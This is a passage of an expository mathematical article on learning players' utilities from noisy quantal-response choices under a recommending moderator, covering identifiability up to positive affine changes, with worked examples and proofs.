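# Learning Players' Utilities from Quantal-Response Choices: What Can Be Identified and How Many Observations It Takes

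## The game, the noisy choices and the learning problem

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer from players' behaviour their utilities, which are numbers expressing how much each player values each outcome. Ordinary game theory starts from the utilities and predicts behaviour, but in practice an observer often sees the behaviour without knowing the utilities. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online shop that sees what its customers buy at different prices but has only limited knowledge of what the goods are worth to them.

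Real choices are also noisy. The same person facing the same options does not always pick the same one. Noise of the right kind can help the observer, because a player who often takes the second-best option probably loses little by it. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who recommends actions to the players and sees whether they comply. They proved that under one model of noisy choice the observer can recover every player's utilities, up to changes that affect nobody's choices, and that the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. They were motivated by digital platforms that recommend routes, prices or bids to users whose interests interact and whose utilities the platform cannot see.

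### Games, beliefs and best responses

A finite game has a set of players, each with a finite list of actions and a utility function. The utility function assigns a number to every action profile, which is a combination of one action per player. If two drivers each choose among three roads, there are nine profiles, so an observer must find eighteen numbers to know both drivers' utilities.

Each of a player's actions has a utility vector, which lists her utility from that action against each combination of the other players' actions. In the example below, the player has three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, and her opponent plays L or R. Only her own utilities matter for now.

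| Her action | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 | 0 |
| *b* | 3 | 2 |
| *c* | 0 | 4 |

Her utility vectors are therefore *a* = (4, 0), *b* = (3, 2) and *c* = (0, 4). Action *a* is a bet on L, *c* is a bet on R, and *b* is a hedge.

She has to choose without knowing what the opponent will do, so she relies on a belief, a probability distribution over the others' actions. Here one number is enough: p, the probability of L. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities with these probabilities as weights:

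- *a* is worth 4p
- *b* is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p
- *c* is worth 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p

A best response is an action with the highest expected utility given the belief. She is indifferent between *a* and *b* when 4p = 2 + p, which gives p = 2/3, and between *b* and *c* when 2 + p = 4 − 4p, which gives p = 2/5. Actions *a* and *c* tie at p = 1/2, where both have expected utility 2, but *b* is better there, with expected utility 2.5. Her best response is therefore *c* when p is below 2/5, *b* when p is between 2/5 and 2/3, and *a* when p is above 2/3.

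All these comparisons depend only on differences between utilities. The utility-difference vector w(*a*, *b*) lists what the player gains by playing *b* instead of *a*, for each thing the opponent might do. In the example it is (3 − 4, 2 − 0) = (−1, 2), so by switching she loses 1 against L and gains 2 against R. Similarly, w(*b*, *c*) = (−3, 2), and w(*a*, *c*) is always the sum of these two vectors, here (−4, 4). The expected gain from switching from *a* to *b* is −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p, which is zero at p = 2/3, the indifference point already found.

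### The ordinary logit rule

A perfect best responder plays *b* every time when p = 0.41 and *c* every time when p = 0.39, although the two actions differ in value by only 0.05 in either case. Quantal-response models replace this abrupt switch by giving each action a probability that rises with its expected utility. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, used "quantal" for decisions whose outcome is one item from a list, such as a vote or an occupation, rather than an amount, such as how much meat a household buys.

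The standard version is the logit rule. If U(*a*) is the expected utility of *a*, then

P(*a*) = exp(β·U(*a*)) / [exp(β·U(*a*)) + exp(β·U(*b*)) + exp(β·U(*c*))]

and similarly for the other actions, with one term in the denominator for every action available. The number β, which many authors write as λ, is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the player ignores her utilities and picks every action equally often, and as β grows her behaviour approaches best response. In the example with p = 1/2 and β = 1, she plays *b* about 45 per cent of the time and *a* and *c* about 27 per cent each. Raising β to 4 brings *b* to about 79 per cent. A value of β means little without the scale of the utilities, however. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, point out that its unit is the inverse of utility, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves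 all the probabilities as they were.

The formula comes from psychology. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes early experiments in which subjects compared the intensities of two lights or two sounds, and their answers were most erratic when the difference was small. In 1927 Thurstone proposed that a person draws a new random value for each option at every choice and takes the option with the highest draw. In 1959 Luce instead assumed that the odds between two options stay the same when further options become available, an axiom now called independence from irrelevant alternatives. This axiom implies that each option has a positive scale value and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its value.

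The simplest scale value is the payoff itself, but Goeree and colleagues note two problems with it. Payoffs can be negative, and adding a constant to all of them changes the probabilities even though the differences between payoffs stay the same. In the example at p = 1/2, the payoffs 2, 2.5 and 2 would give *b* a share of 38 per cent, and adding 10 to each payoff would lower it to 34 per cent. Exponentials avoid both problems because they are always positive and an added constant becomes a common factor that cancels from the fraction.

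The two lines of work turned out to describe the same behaviour. Train (2012) recounts the steps in *Logit*. Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with utility maximisation. Marley then showed that Thurstone's kind of random utility leads to the logit formula if the random part has an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974. A logit player can therefore be seen either as someone who makes mistakes or as someone who always maximises a utility with a random term the observer cannot see.

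Luce's axiom can give implausible predictions when two options are nearly identical, which McFadden illustrated with a choice between a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people split evenly between the two, and then a second bicycle becomes available that differs from the first only in colour. We would expect half of them still to take the pony. But under the axiom, the odds between the pony and each bicycle must stay even, so the pony's share falls to a third.

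McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended these models to games, where the value of an action depends on the choices of other players, who are also noisy. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player responds noisily to the actual choice probabilities of the others. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists and that, in the logit case, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which every player best-responds to the others' play, as the noise vanishes. For any finite β, every action in a logit QRE has positive probability, however bad it is, so no observed choice can contradict the model outright.

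### The moderator's protocol

In the model of Alanqary and colleagues, the observer is a moderator who knows who the players are and which actions each has, but not their utilities. The moderator takes no action in the game, pays nobody and cannot compel anybody. Each round runs as follows.

1. The moderator commits to a recommendation mechanism x, a probability distribution over action profiles, and all the players learn what x is.
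2. The moderator draws one profile from x and privately tells each player her own part of it.
3. Each player works out from x and from her own recommendation how likely the others' various actions are.
4. Each player follows the recommendation or deviates to another action.
5. The moderator sees the actions that all the players took, and learns nothing else about their utilities.

The moderator then repeats the same mechanism or tries a new one. Because the players' beliefs come from x, the moderator can steer those beliefs. This differs greatly from QRE, where beliefs must match the other players' noisy behaviour.

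Here is a mechanism for the three-action example. The middle columns give the probability of each profile.

| Player hears | Opponent hears L | Opponent hears R | Her belief in L | Her best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3/4 | *a* |
| *b* | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1/2 | *b* |
| *c* | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1/6 | *c* |

The player hears *a* with probability 0.40, and with probability 0.30 she hears *a* while the opponent hears L. If she hears *a* and expects him to comply, her belief in L is therefore 0.30/0.40 = 3/4. This is above 2/3, so *a* is her best response. Following the recommendation is also a best response for the other two rows. If the opponent also cannot gain by departing from his recommendations, then x is a correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over action profiles such that no player, having heard her recommendation, can do better by playing something else.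 Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974.

Now suppose the moderator changes the first row to 0.20 and 0.20. Hearing *a* now leaves the player with a belief of 1/2, and *b* becomes better than *a* by 0.5. Alanqary and colleagues measure such temptations by the incentive to deviate, written φ(*a*, *b*), which is the utility-difference vector weighted by the probabilities in the row for *a*:

φ(*a*, *b*) = 0.20 × (−1) + 0.20 × 2 = 0.20

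This is the gain of 0.5 multiplied by 0.40, the probability that the player hears *a*. Dividing by that probability would give her expected gain once she has heard the recommendation. Alanqary and colleagues omit the division because it would rescale all her options by the same factor without changing their ranking. A mechanism is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has a positive incentive to deviate from any recommendation.

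### The improvement-only rule

Alanqary and colleagues analyse two models of how players react. In one, each player chooses a best response, at random if several actions tie. They call the other quantal response, but it is not the ordinary logit rule. A player who hears *a* plays an action *a′* with probability

- proportional to exp(β·φ(*a*, *a′*)) if φ(*a*, *a′*) ≥ 0
- zero if φ(*a*, *a′*) < 0

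We can call this the improvement-only rule. Alanqary and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it departs from the classical model, in which every action has positive probability. They argue that a recommendation gives the player a reference point, and that she considers only alternatives that do at least as well.

The noise is therefore one-sided, in that the player never switches to an action worse than the recommended one. She may well stick with bad advice, since the recommended action has an incentive of zero and so a weight of exp(0) = 1, and she may settle for a small improvement when a larger one is available. The footnote gives a rationale for this rule but no evidence that real people err this way.

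Let p = 1/2 and β = 1 for all three kinds of player. The moderator always recommends the same action to the improvement-only player, so her incentive to deviate equals her actual expected gain.

| Type of player | Plays *a* | Plays *b* | Plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responder | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary logit | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Improvement-only, hears *a* | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Improvement-only, hears *b* | 0% | 100% | 0% |
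| Improvement-only, hears *c* | 27% | 45% | 27% |

The best responder plays *b* whatever she hears. The improvement-only player also plays *b* when it is recommended, because both alternatives are worse. When she hears *a* or *c*, she chooses just as an ordinary logit player would, but only because *a* and *c* are tied, which leaves no action worse than the advice. At p = 0.6 they are no longer tied, as *a* is worth 2.4, *b* 2.6 and *c* 1.6. An ordinary logit player still plays *c* about 17 per cent of the time, but an improvement-only player who hears *a* never plays it and chooses *a* 45 per cent of the time and *b* 55 per cent.

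The quantal-response set is the set of actions that have positive probability under the improvement-only rule. For a player who hears *a*, it is {*a*, *b*, *c*} at p = 1/2 and {*a*, *b*} at p = 0.6. At p = 0.7, *a* is the best action, so the set is {*a*}.

Alanqary and colleagues let the moderator use only these sets. The inference ignores how often each action occurs, including the difference between 45 and 27 per cent in the table. Their practical reason is that the moderator does not know β, or more generally the exact probabilities with which players choose, and so could not translate frequencies into utilities. The sets are the same for every finite β. However, the inference depends on the rule giving zero probability to actions worse than the advice. If players occasionally took such actions, the moderator would misread them as improvements.

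Under the ordinary logit rule every action can always occur, so the sets would be useless and an observer has to count how often each action is played. Wu and colleagues do this in a model where a leader publicly commits to a mixed strategy (a probability for each of the leader's actions) and a single follower responds by the ordinary logit rule with a known rationality parameter. In one of their examples, the follower earns 0.9 from one action and 1 from another, whatever the leader does. A best responder would never play the first action, so the leader would learn nothing about how much worse it is. With a rationality parameter of 7.6, which Wu and colleagues cite from experiments on human behaviour, the follower plays it about 32 per cent of the time, and the leader can work out the gap of 0.1 from that frequency.

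The moderator does not see a quantal-response set directly, because each round yields only one action per player. Seeing *b* once after the recommendation *a* proves that *b* belongs to the set, but the moderator can be confident that *b* is not in the set only after many repetitions without seeing it. The query count is therefore tracked separately from the sample count. The query count is the number of different mechanisms the moderator tries, and the sample count is the number of individual choices the moderator observes. The logarithmic growth in the main result refers to the query count.

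Suppose the moderator in the example keeps recommending *a* and raises the player's belief p in L from one mechanism to the next. Action *c* drops out of her quantal-response set as p passes 1/2, and *b* drops out as p passes 2/3. By using more mechanisms, the moderator can locate these thresholds more precisely, and it can do the same when recommending *b* or *c*, but it never sees the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 0 that produced them. The learning problem is to determine which other utilities would have produced the same thresholds, and how many mechanisms the moderator needs to learn the utilities to a given precision.

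## What no choice data can reveal: utilities up to a positive affine change

In the three-action example, the player's utility vectors against L and R were *a* = (4, 0), *b* = (3, 2) and *c* = (0, 4). Suppose her utilities were instead *a* = (5, 1), *b* = (3, 5) and *c* = (−3, 9). At belief p in L, the three actions would then be worth 1 + 4p, 5 − 2p and 9 − 12p. Actions *a* and *b* would tie at p = 2/3, *a* and *c* at p = 1/2, and *b* and *c* at p = 2/5, just as before. A moderator who tried every possible mechanism would find the same quantal-response sets for both versions of the player.

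The second set of utilities comes from the first by doubling every number, then subtracting 3 from each utility against L and adding 1 to each utility against R. Changes of this kind define positive affine equivalence. Two games with the same players and actions are equivalent if, for every player, there is a positive number λ and a vector t such that

v(*a*, s) = λ·u(*a*, s) + t(s)

for each of her actions *a* and each combination s of the others' actions. Here u and v are her utilities in the two games. The factor λ is the same throughout her table, while t has one entry for each s. Each player has her own λ and t. Alanqary and colleagues call a game learnable if the moderator's observations rule out every game that is not equivalent to it in this sense.

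The proof that no comparison changes takes a few lines. Let q(s) be the probability that the player gives to s, and let U(*a*) and V(*a*) be the expected utilities of *a* in the two games. Then

V(*a*) = Σ q(s)·[λ·u(*a*, s) + t(s)] = λ·U(*a*) + T, where T = Σ q(s)·t(s).

The number T depends on her belief but not on her action, so it cancels when she compares two actions:

V(*a′*) − V(*a*) = λ·[U(*a′*) − U(*a*)].

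Since λ is positive, both differences have the same sign, so she ranks her actions in the same order in both games at any given belief, including one in which the others' actions are correlated. Equivalent games therefore have the same best responses, quantal-response sets, Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria.

Counting how often she plays each action would not help either, because t also cancels from the choice probabilities and an unknown β can offset λ.

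### One constant for each thing the others might do

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem allows less freedom. If a person can rank all lotteries over a set of outcomes, the theorem fixes her utilities up to a positive factor and a single added constant. If we could offer a player a choice between "both play L for sure" and "both play R for sure", we would learn something about how her utilities against L compare with those against R. But in a game she chooses only her own action. She compares *a* with *b* under a fixed belief about her opponent, so she never chooses between his playing L and his playing R.

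The factor λ, by contrast, cannot vary with the opponent's action. If we double only the utilities against R, the vectors for *a* and *b* become (4, 0) and (3, 4), and the tie between them moves from p = 2/3 to p = 4/5. A player who is unsure what her opponent will do has to weigh what she gains if the opponent plays L against what she loses if the opponent plays R, and her choices show the rate at which she trades one for the other.

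In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan and colleagues (2010) call the added term the nonstrategic component of a game. They proved that every finite game splits uniquely into this component, in which a player's own action doesn't affect her utility, and two others that contain all the strategic content. The nonstrategic component has one free number per player for each combination of the others' actions. For the two drivers who each choose among three roads, that makes three per driver, or six in total. Subtracting these six and the two unknown scale factors from the eighteen utilities leaves at most ten numbers that the moderator can learn.

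### Why recovered utilities do not measure welfare

The missing numbers matter for judging which outcome is better for the players. In one prisoner's dilemma, the row player's utility vectors are C = (3, 0) for cooperating and D = (5, 1) for defecting, where the first entry applies if the column player cooperates and the second if the column player defects. The column player has the same utilities with the roles swapped. Adding 4 to each player's utility whenever the other player defects means adding t = (0, 4) to both of the row player's vectors.

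| What the players do | Original utilities (row, column) | After the change (row, column) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the column player defects | 0, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Only the row player defects | 5, 0 | 5, 4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |

In both versions the row player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so she responds in the same way to every recommendation. In the original game both players would be better off if both cooperated, but in the changed game mutual defection gives each of them their highest utility. A moderator who made them cooperate would therefore help them in the original game and harm them in the changed one, and could not tell from their choices which game they were playing.

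(The quantal-response sets reveal even less here than in most games. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so they show only that both gains are positive, and gains of 1 and 50 would produce the same sets. The main theorem of Alanqary and colleagues excludes such games by assuming that no action is weakly dominated.)

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, represent a game as a network, which makes the gap easy to see. The network has a node for every action profile and a link between any two profiles that differ in one player's action. Each link records the gain or loss of the player who moves. On the path from mutual cooperation to mutual defection where the row player switches first, the first link records her gain of 2 and the second records the column player's gain from his own switch. The network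 doesn't record how his switch changes her payoff, which we would need to know to compare the two outcomes from her point of view.

For the same reason, recovered utilities do not show how much one player's action helps another. In the original dilemma, the column player's switch from defection to cooperation raises the row player's utility by 3 if she cooperates and by 4 if she defects. After the change, the same switch lowers her utility by 1 if she cooperates and has no effect if she defects, so even the sign of the effect is unknown. The difference between the two effects is 1 in both versions, and it can be recovered because it equals how much his switch increases her gain from defecting.

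An analyst has to pick a value for t to write the utilities down, and conventions that look neutral can mislead. Candogan and colleagues normalise utilities so that, for each combination of the other players' actions, a player's utilities sum to zero over her own actions. In the original dilemma, this turns C into (−1, −0.5) and D into (1, 0.5). Mutual cooperation is then worth −1 to the row player and mutual defection 0.5, although she actually prefers mutual cooperation. Setting every utility from C to zero also reverses the order, because mutual cooperation is then worth 0 and mutual defection 1.

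Comparing utilities between players is a separate problem because each player has her own λ. Suppose a route recommendation raises one driver's utility by 2 and lowers another's by 1. If we multiply all the second driver's utilities by ten and adjust her λ to match, both drivers respond as before, but the recommendation now lowers total utility. The same problem affects how Alanqary and colleagues score a moderator. Their measure, regret, adds up each player's incentive to deviate from the recommended action to the one she chose, over all players and rounds. A player whose utilities are on a scale ten times larger counts ten times as much in the sum. Zero regret means the same thing on every scale because none of the terms can be negative, but the size of a positive regret depends on scales that the players' choices cannot determine.

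Outside information can resolve part of this ambiguity. Suppose a driver can also stay at home, and the moderator knows that traffic doesn't affect her when she does. Then t must have the same value for every combination of the other drivers' routes, so it is a single constant, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The moderator could then tell which traffic patterns are better for the driver, but still not whether her gain outweighs another driver's loss.

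### Utilities from rankings at every belief

Under the improvement-only rule, a moderator with unlimited observations can work out a player's complete ranking of her actions at any belief by holding the belief fixed and recommending each action in turn. In the three-action example at p = 0.6, the quantal-response set is {*b*} when the moderator recommends *b*, {*a*, *b*} when he recommends *a*, and {*a*, *b*, *c*} when he recommends *c*, so the player ranks *b* first, *a* second and *c* third.

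Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001, published in a journal in 2003) started from rankings of this kind in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*. Their decision maker ranks her acts, with ties allowed, for every probability distribution over the states, which in a game are the opponents' strategies. They gave conditions under which a single matrix, with one utility for each pair of act and state, reproduces all the rankings through expected utility, and they described this matrix as "almost-unique".

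The central condition is the diversity axiom, which *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity* (Perea, 2025) states as the requirement that the person hold every strict ordering of at most four choices at some belief. The axiom rules out weak dominance between two choices, because each must be strictly better than the other at some belief. It also rules out three choices whose utility vectors lie on one line, because the expected utility of the middle choice would always lie between the other two and that choice could never come first. Once these cases are excluded, two utility matrices produce the same rankings only if they differ by a positive factor and an added number for each state, which is positive affine equivalence. The next section proves the corresponding result for quantal-response sets.

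Perea objects that the diversity axiom excludes many natural cases, even when no choice is weakly dominated. The three-action example is one of them. As p rises from 0 to 1, the player's ranking changes at 2/5, 1/2 and 2/3, so she holds only four of the six possible orderings, and *b* is never last. No player with three actions can satisfy the axiom if her opponent has only two, because three ties divide the range of beliefs into at most four intervals. Perea replaces diversity with two axioms based on the idea that the strength of a preference between two choices varies linearly with the belief. He proves that, when no choice is weakly dominated, the new set of axioms holds exactly when an expected-utility representation exists.

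Gilboa and Schmeidler also point out that a matrix derived from people's choices in a game includes whatever they feel because they are playing that game, which a utility function derived in another setting, say from choices between cash lotteries, leaves out. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects, and neither gets anything after a rejection. A responder who turns down 1 dollar out of 10 may be maximising a utility that includes the satisfaction of refusing. Gilboa and Schmeidler write that their matrix incorporates "all psychological or sociological determinants of well-being" that come from the game, but choices cannot reveal all of these. If a mean offer hurts the responder equally whether she accepts or rejects it, the hurt depends only on the proposer's action and therefore belongs to t.

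### Changes that are harmless in every game

Positive affine changes to utilities never affect best responses or equilibria. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer (2024) asked whether any other changes have this property. They considered separable transformations, which compute each new utility only from the same player's old utility in the same action profile. The function used can differ for every player and profile, and it need not be continuous. They proved that if such a transformation preserves the set of Nash equilibria in every game with the given players and actions, it must be positive affine. The same holds if it preserves every player's best responses in every such game.

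Cubing every utility, for instance, is separable and preserves their order. In the three-action example it gives *a* = (64, 0), *b* = (27, 8) and *c* = (0, 64). The hedge *b* now has an expected utility of at most 27, while the better of *a* and *c* always has at least 32. So *b* is never a best response, although before cubing it was one for every p from 2/5 to 2/3.

The proof applies the transformation to simple games. If every player gets the same utility z in every profile, all strategy profiles are equilibria. They remain so only if the functions for a player's different actions agree at z. Since z is arbitrary, her functions can depend on the others' actions but not on her own. Next, suppose all players except one have a constant utility of 0. They are indifferent among their actions, so the equilibria depend only on the remaining player's best responses, which the transformation must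 therefore preserve. Finally, suppose she believes that two combinations of the others' actions are equally likely. A gain of 1 under one combination then offsets a loss of 1 under the other, whatever the starting utilities. To preserve this indifference, the functions must turn equal changes in utility into equal changes. An increasing function that does this everywhere is a straight line, and all of a player's lines must have the same slope, though they can have different intercepts.

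The theorem covers transformations that work in every game, so a particular game can still share its best responses with games outside its equivalence class. Tewolde and Conitzer give an example from Liu (1996).

| Row player's action | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Middle | (0, 6) | (2, 5) |
| Bottom | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

If p is the probability of the first column, the best response in both games is Middle up to p = 1/3, Bottom from 1/3 to 2/3, and Top above 2/3. But no positive affine change turns one game into the other. The difference between Top and Bottom is (2, −4) in both games, which requires λ = 1, while the difference between Middle and Bottom shrinks from (−4, 2) to (−2, 1), which requires λ = 1/2. This shrinkage also moves the tie between Top and Middle from p = 1/2 to p = 5/9, but the best responses stay the same because Bottom is better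 than both at those beliefs.

We can write this change as a separable transformation that adds 2 to the utility from Middle in the first column and subtracts 1 in the second. It is harmless in Liu's game but not in general. For example, if all the row player's utilities are zero, she is indifferent at every belief, but after the same transformation she strictly prefers Middle whenever p is above 1/3.

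Separability also matters. Tewolde and Conitzer describe a procedure that repeatedly looks for strictly dominated strategies and replaces their payoffs with a large negative number. It preserves the Nash equilibria of every game, but it can change best responses, and it is not separable because whether it replaces a payoff depends on other payoffs. They also cite two games from von Stengel that have the same equilibrium but different best responses. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and the column player gets 3 by defecting against a cooperator. The second lowers that 3 to 1, so the column player would rather cooperate with a cooperator. The row player still defects whatever the column player does, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium, and an observer who saw only equilibrium play could not tell the two games apart.

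We can easily test whether two known games are positive affine equivalent by solving linear equations for λ and t. It can be much harder to test whether they have the same best responses. Tewolde and Conitzer proved that this problem is co-NP-hard with three or more players, so no algorithm solves it quickly in all cases unless P = NP. Their result assumes that opponents randomise independently, but the moderator's mechanisms can also create correlated beliefs. A player who may hold any belief about the others' joint actions in effect faces a single opponent, and Liu found a polynomial-time method for comparing best responses in two-player games.

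## How quantal-response sets reveal the utilities

The moderator learns from a quantal-response set which actions a player might switch to, but not how much she would gain from switching. Alanqary and colleagues nevertheless prove in Theorem 4 that the sets determine the utilities up to positive affine equivalence in every generic game without weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated if another action never does worse than it and sometimes does better. "Generic" excludes negligible coincidences, and the proof requires that no two actions of a player have identical utilities and that no three of her utility vectors lie on one line.

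Yes-or-no observations can reveal the relative sizes of gains and losses because expected utility is linear in the belief. If switching actions helps the player against R and hurts her against L, the expected gain and loss cancel at exactly one belief, which determines the ratio of the gain to the loss.

### Signs at every belief

When the moderator recommends *a*, action *b* belongs to the player's quantal-response set exactly when her incentive to deviate, φ(*a*, *b*), is zero or more. The sign of φ depends only on her belief, which the moderator can set to any value by choosing how often the opponent hears L when the player hears *a*.

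In the three-action example, the utility vectors are *a* = (4, 0), *b* = (3, 2) and *c* = (0, 4), and p is the player's belief in L. Between the ties, her quantal-response sets are:

| Belief in L | Hears *a* | Hears *b* | Hears *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/5 | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*b*, *c*} | {*c*} |
| 2/5 to 1/2 | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*b*} | {*b*, *c*} |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | {*a*, *b*} | {*b*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
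| above 2/3 | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |

A single set cannot show an exact tie, because an action's membership means only that switching to it does no harm. To detect the tie at p = 2/3, the moderator has to recommend *a* and *b* in turn at that belief and find each action in the other's set. Alanqary and colleagues write, without this qualification, that the feedback reveals the sign of the incentive. Their proof has no gap here, because they call two games indistinguishable only if the sets agree for every recommendation.

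### From signs to proportions

The next step is a lemma about two vectors, w and w′, each with at least one positive and one negative entry. If the weighted sums Σ q(s)·w(s) and Σ q(s)·w′(s) have the same sign for every belief q, then w′ = λw for some positive number λ.

To prove it, begin with beliefs that are certain of one combination s of the others' actions. The sum is then just the entry for s, so w and w′ have the same sign in every entry, and a zero in one is a zero in the other. Now take a positive entry w(i) and a negative entry w(j), and let the player think j is t times as likely as i. The sign of the sum is the sign of

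w(i) + t·w(j),

which is positive for small t, negative for large t and zero at t = −w(i)/w(j). The sum for w′ must change sign at the same t, so w′(i)/w′(j) = w(i)/w(j). Put differently, the factor that turns w(i) into w′(i) also turns w(j) into w′(j). Since this is true of every positive entry paired with every negative one, a single factor λ serves for the whole vector.

Suppose the opponent has three actions, and a switch gains the player 3 against the first but loses her 1 against the second and 2 against the third. If she considers only the first two possible, she is indifferent when the second is three times as likely as the first. If she considers only the first and third possible, she is indifferent when the third is one and a half times as likely as the first. These two ties give the proportions 3 : −1 : −2. The moderator learns nothing by mixing only the second and third actions,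 because the switch hurts her against both, so it has to compare each loss with the gain against the first action.

The same argument works with several opponents, although it may need correlated beliefs. Suppose a switch helps when two opponents both play L and hurts when both play R. The argument then requires the player to believe that only these two combinations can occur. The moderator can produce this belief by recommending L to both or R to both.

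In the three-action example, a tie at belief p means that the loss against L times p equals the gain against R times 1 − p. The loss and the gain are therefore in the proportion (1 − p) to p. The three ties, at 2/3, 2/5 and 1/2, give

- w(*a*, *b*) = x·(−1/3, 2/3)
- w(*b*, *c*) = y·(−3/5, 2/5)
- w(*a*, *c*) = z·(−1/2, 1/2)

where x, y and z are positive numbers that the moderator does not yet know.

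### One scale for each player

Since w(*a*, *c*) = w(*a*, *b*) + w(*b*, *c*), the example gives one equation for each column:

- against L: x/3 + 3y/5 = z/2
- against R: 2x/3 + 2y/5 = z/2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives x/3 = y/5, and adding the two gives z = x + y. Choosing x = 3 gives y = 5 and z = 8, so the three vectors are (−1, 2), (−3, 2) and (−4, 4), which are the true utility differences. Any other choice of x would multiply all three vectors by the same number.

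For the general proof, suppose that another game has the same quantal-response sets. By the lemma, its utility-difference vectors are λ₁·w(*a*, *b*), λ₂·w(*b*, *c*) and λ₃·w(*a*, *c*), with positive factors that might differ. But the differences must also add up in the other game:

λ₃·w(*a*, *c*) = λ₁·w(*a*, *b*) + λ₂·w(*b*, *c*)

Replacing w(*a*, *c*) with the sum of the other two vectors and collecting terms gives

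(λ₃ − λ₁)·w(*a*, *b*) + (λ₃ − λ₂)·w(*b*, *c*) = 0.

Since the three utility vectors do not lie on one line, w(*a*, *b*) and w(*b*, *c*) are not multiples of each other. The equation can therefore hold only if both coefficients are zero, which means the three factors are equal. If the player has a fourth action *d*, the same argument for *b*, *c* and *d* shows that the pair *c*, *d* has the same factor as the pair *b*, *c*, and so on through all her actions. If she has only two actions, there is only one utility-difference vector and so only one factor.

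The last step is to rebuild the utilities from their differences. Let u be the player's utilities in the true game and v her utilities in the other game. For any reference action *r*, let t = v(*r*) − λ·u(*r*). The difference in utility between any other action and *r* is λ times as large in v as in u, so v = λu + t for all her actions, which is positive affine equivalence. In the example, the moderator could set *a* to (0, 0) and obtain *b* = (−1, 2) and *c* = (−4, 4), which differ from the original utilities only by t = (−4, 0).

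Theorem 4 does not need the diversity axiom of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which fails in this example. They had more to prove because they derived the existence of utilities from rankings, whereas Theorem 4 assumes that the players have utilities and concerns only whether another set of utilities would fit.

### What happens when utility vectors lie on one line

Suppose we lower the hedge *b* from (3, 2) to (3, 1). All three utility vectors now lie on the line where the two utilities add up to 4, and all three ties occur at p = 1/2. The player ranks *a* above *b* above *c* when p is above 1/2 and reverses the ranking when p is below it. If *b* were (1, 3), it would be close to *c* instead of *a*, but her rankings and every quantal-response set would be the same. Moving *b* from (3, 1) to (1, 3) multiplies the utility difference between *a* and *b* by 3 and the difference between *b* and *c* by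 1/3, and the two still add up to the difference between *a* and *c*.

With only two possible opponent's actions, the location of the ties shows what has gone wrong. The equations for x, y and z imply that

(tie of *a* and *c*) = [x·(tie of *a* and *b*) + y·(tie of *b* and *c*)] / (x + y).

The tie between *a* and *c* is thus a weighted average of the other two, and its position between them determines the ratio of x to y. In the original example, 1/2 is 1/10 above 2/5 and 1/6 below 2/3, so the ratio of the distances is 3/5. When all three ties coincide, the ratio of x to y can't be found this way.

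Exact coincidences are negligible, but near coincidences matter because they make the utilities hard to recover from imprecise measurements. If *b* is (3, 1.1), the ties are at about 0.524, 0.492 and 0.500, and the true ratio of x to y is 0.36. A moderator who estimated the last tie at 0.505 would infer a ratio of 0.72, twice the correct value. In the original example, the same error would change the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.65. Theorem 4 covers both games because it assumes the moderator has unlimited observations.

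### What happens when one action dominates another

If one action is better than another whatever the opponents do, the sign of the incentive never changes, so there is no tie to locate. This is why the moderator in the prisoner's dilemma could not learn even the ratio between the two gains from defecting.

Dominance survives small changes in the utilities, unlike the coincidence of three vectors lying on one line. How much the condition excludes depends on the size of the game. If we drew a player's utilities independently from a continuous distribution, one of two given actions would dominate the other with probability 2 × (1/2)^d, where d is the number of combinations of the others' actions. This is 1/2 against a single opponent with two actions, and 1/256 against two opponents with three actions each. If the player has three actions and a single opponent has two, as in the example, only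 one random table in six would have no dominated action. Real utilities are not random draws, and a player may well have an option that is bad whatever the others do.

### An earlier theorem

Morris and Ui (2003) had already proved essentially the same identification result in *Best Response Equivalence*, though they were not trying to learn players' utilities. They studied potential games, in which a single function of the action profile changes by exactly as much as the utility of whichever player switches actions. They wanted to know which other games share enough of the players' behaviour with potential games for the known theorems to carry over. Equivalence between games was useful for that purpose, but it limits what the moderator can learn from observations.

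They call two games better-response equivalent if, for every player and every pair of strategies, the same beliefs make the first strategy at least as good as the second in both games. This is the same as having identical quantal-response sets, because *b* is in the set for a player who hears *a* exactly when her belief makes *b* at least as good as *a*. They call positive affine equivalence VNM-equivalence, after von Neumann and Morgenstern.

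Their Proposition 1 covers games with and without dominated strategies. It assumes that a strategy which never does worse than another always does strictly better, as is true in generic games. Two such games are better-response equivalent if and only if

- the same strategies strictly dominate each other in both games, and
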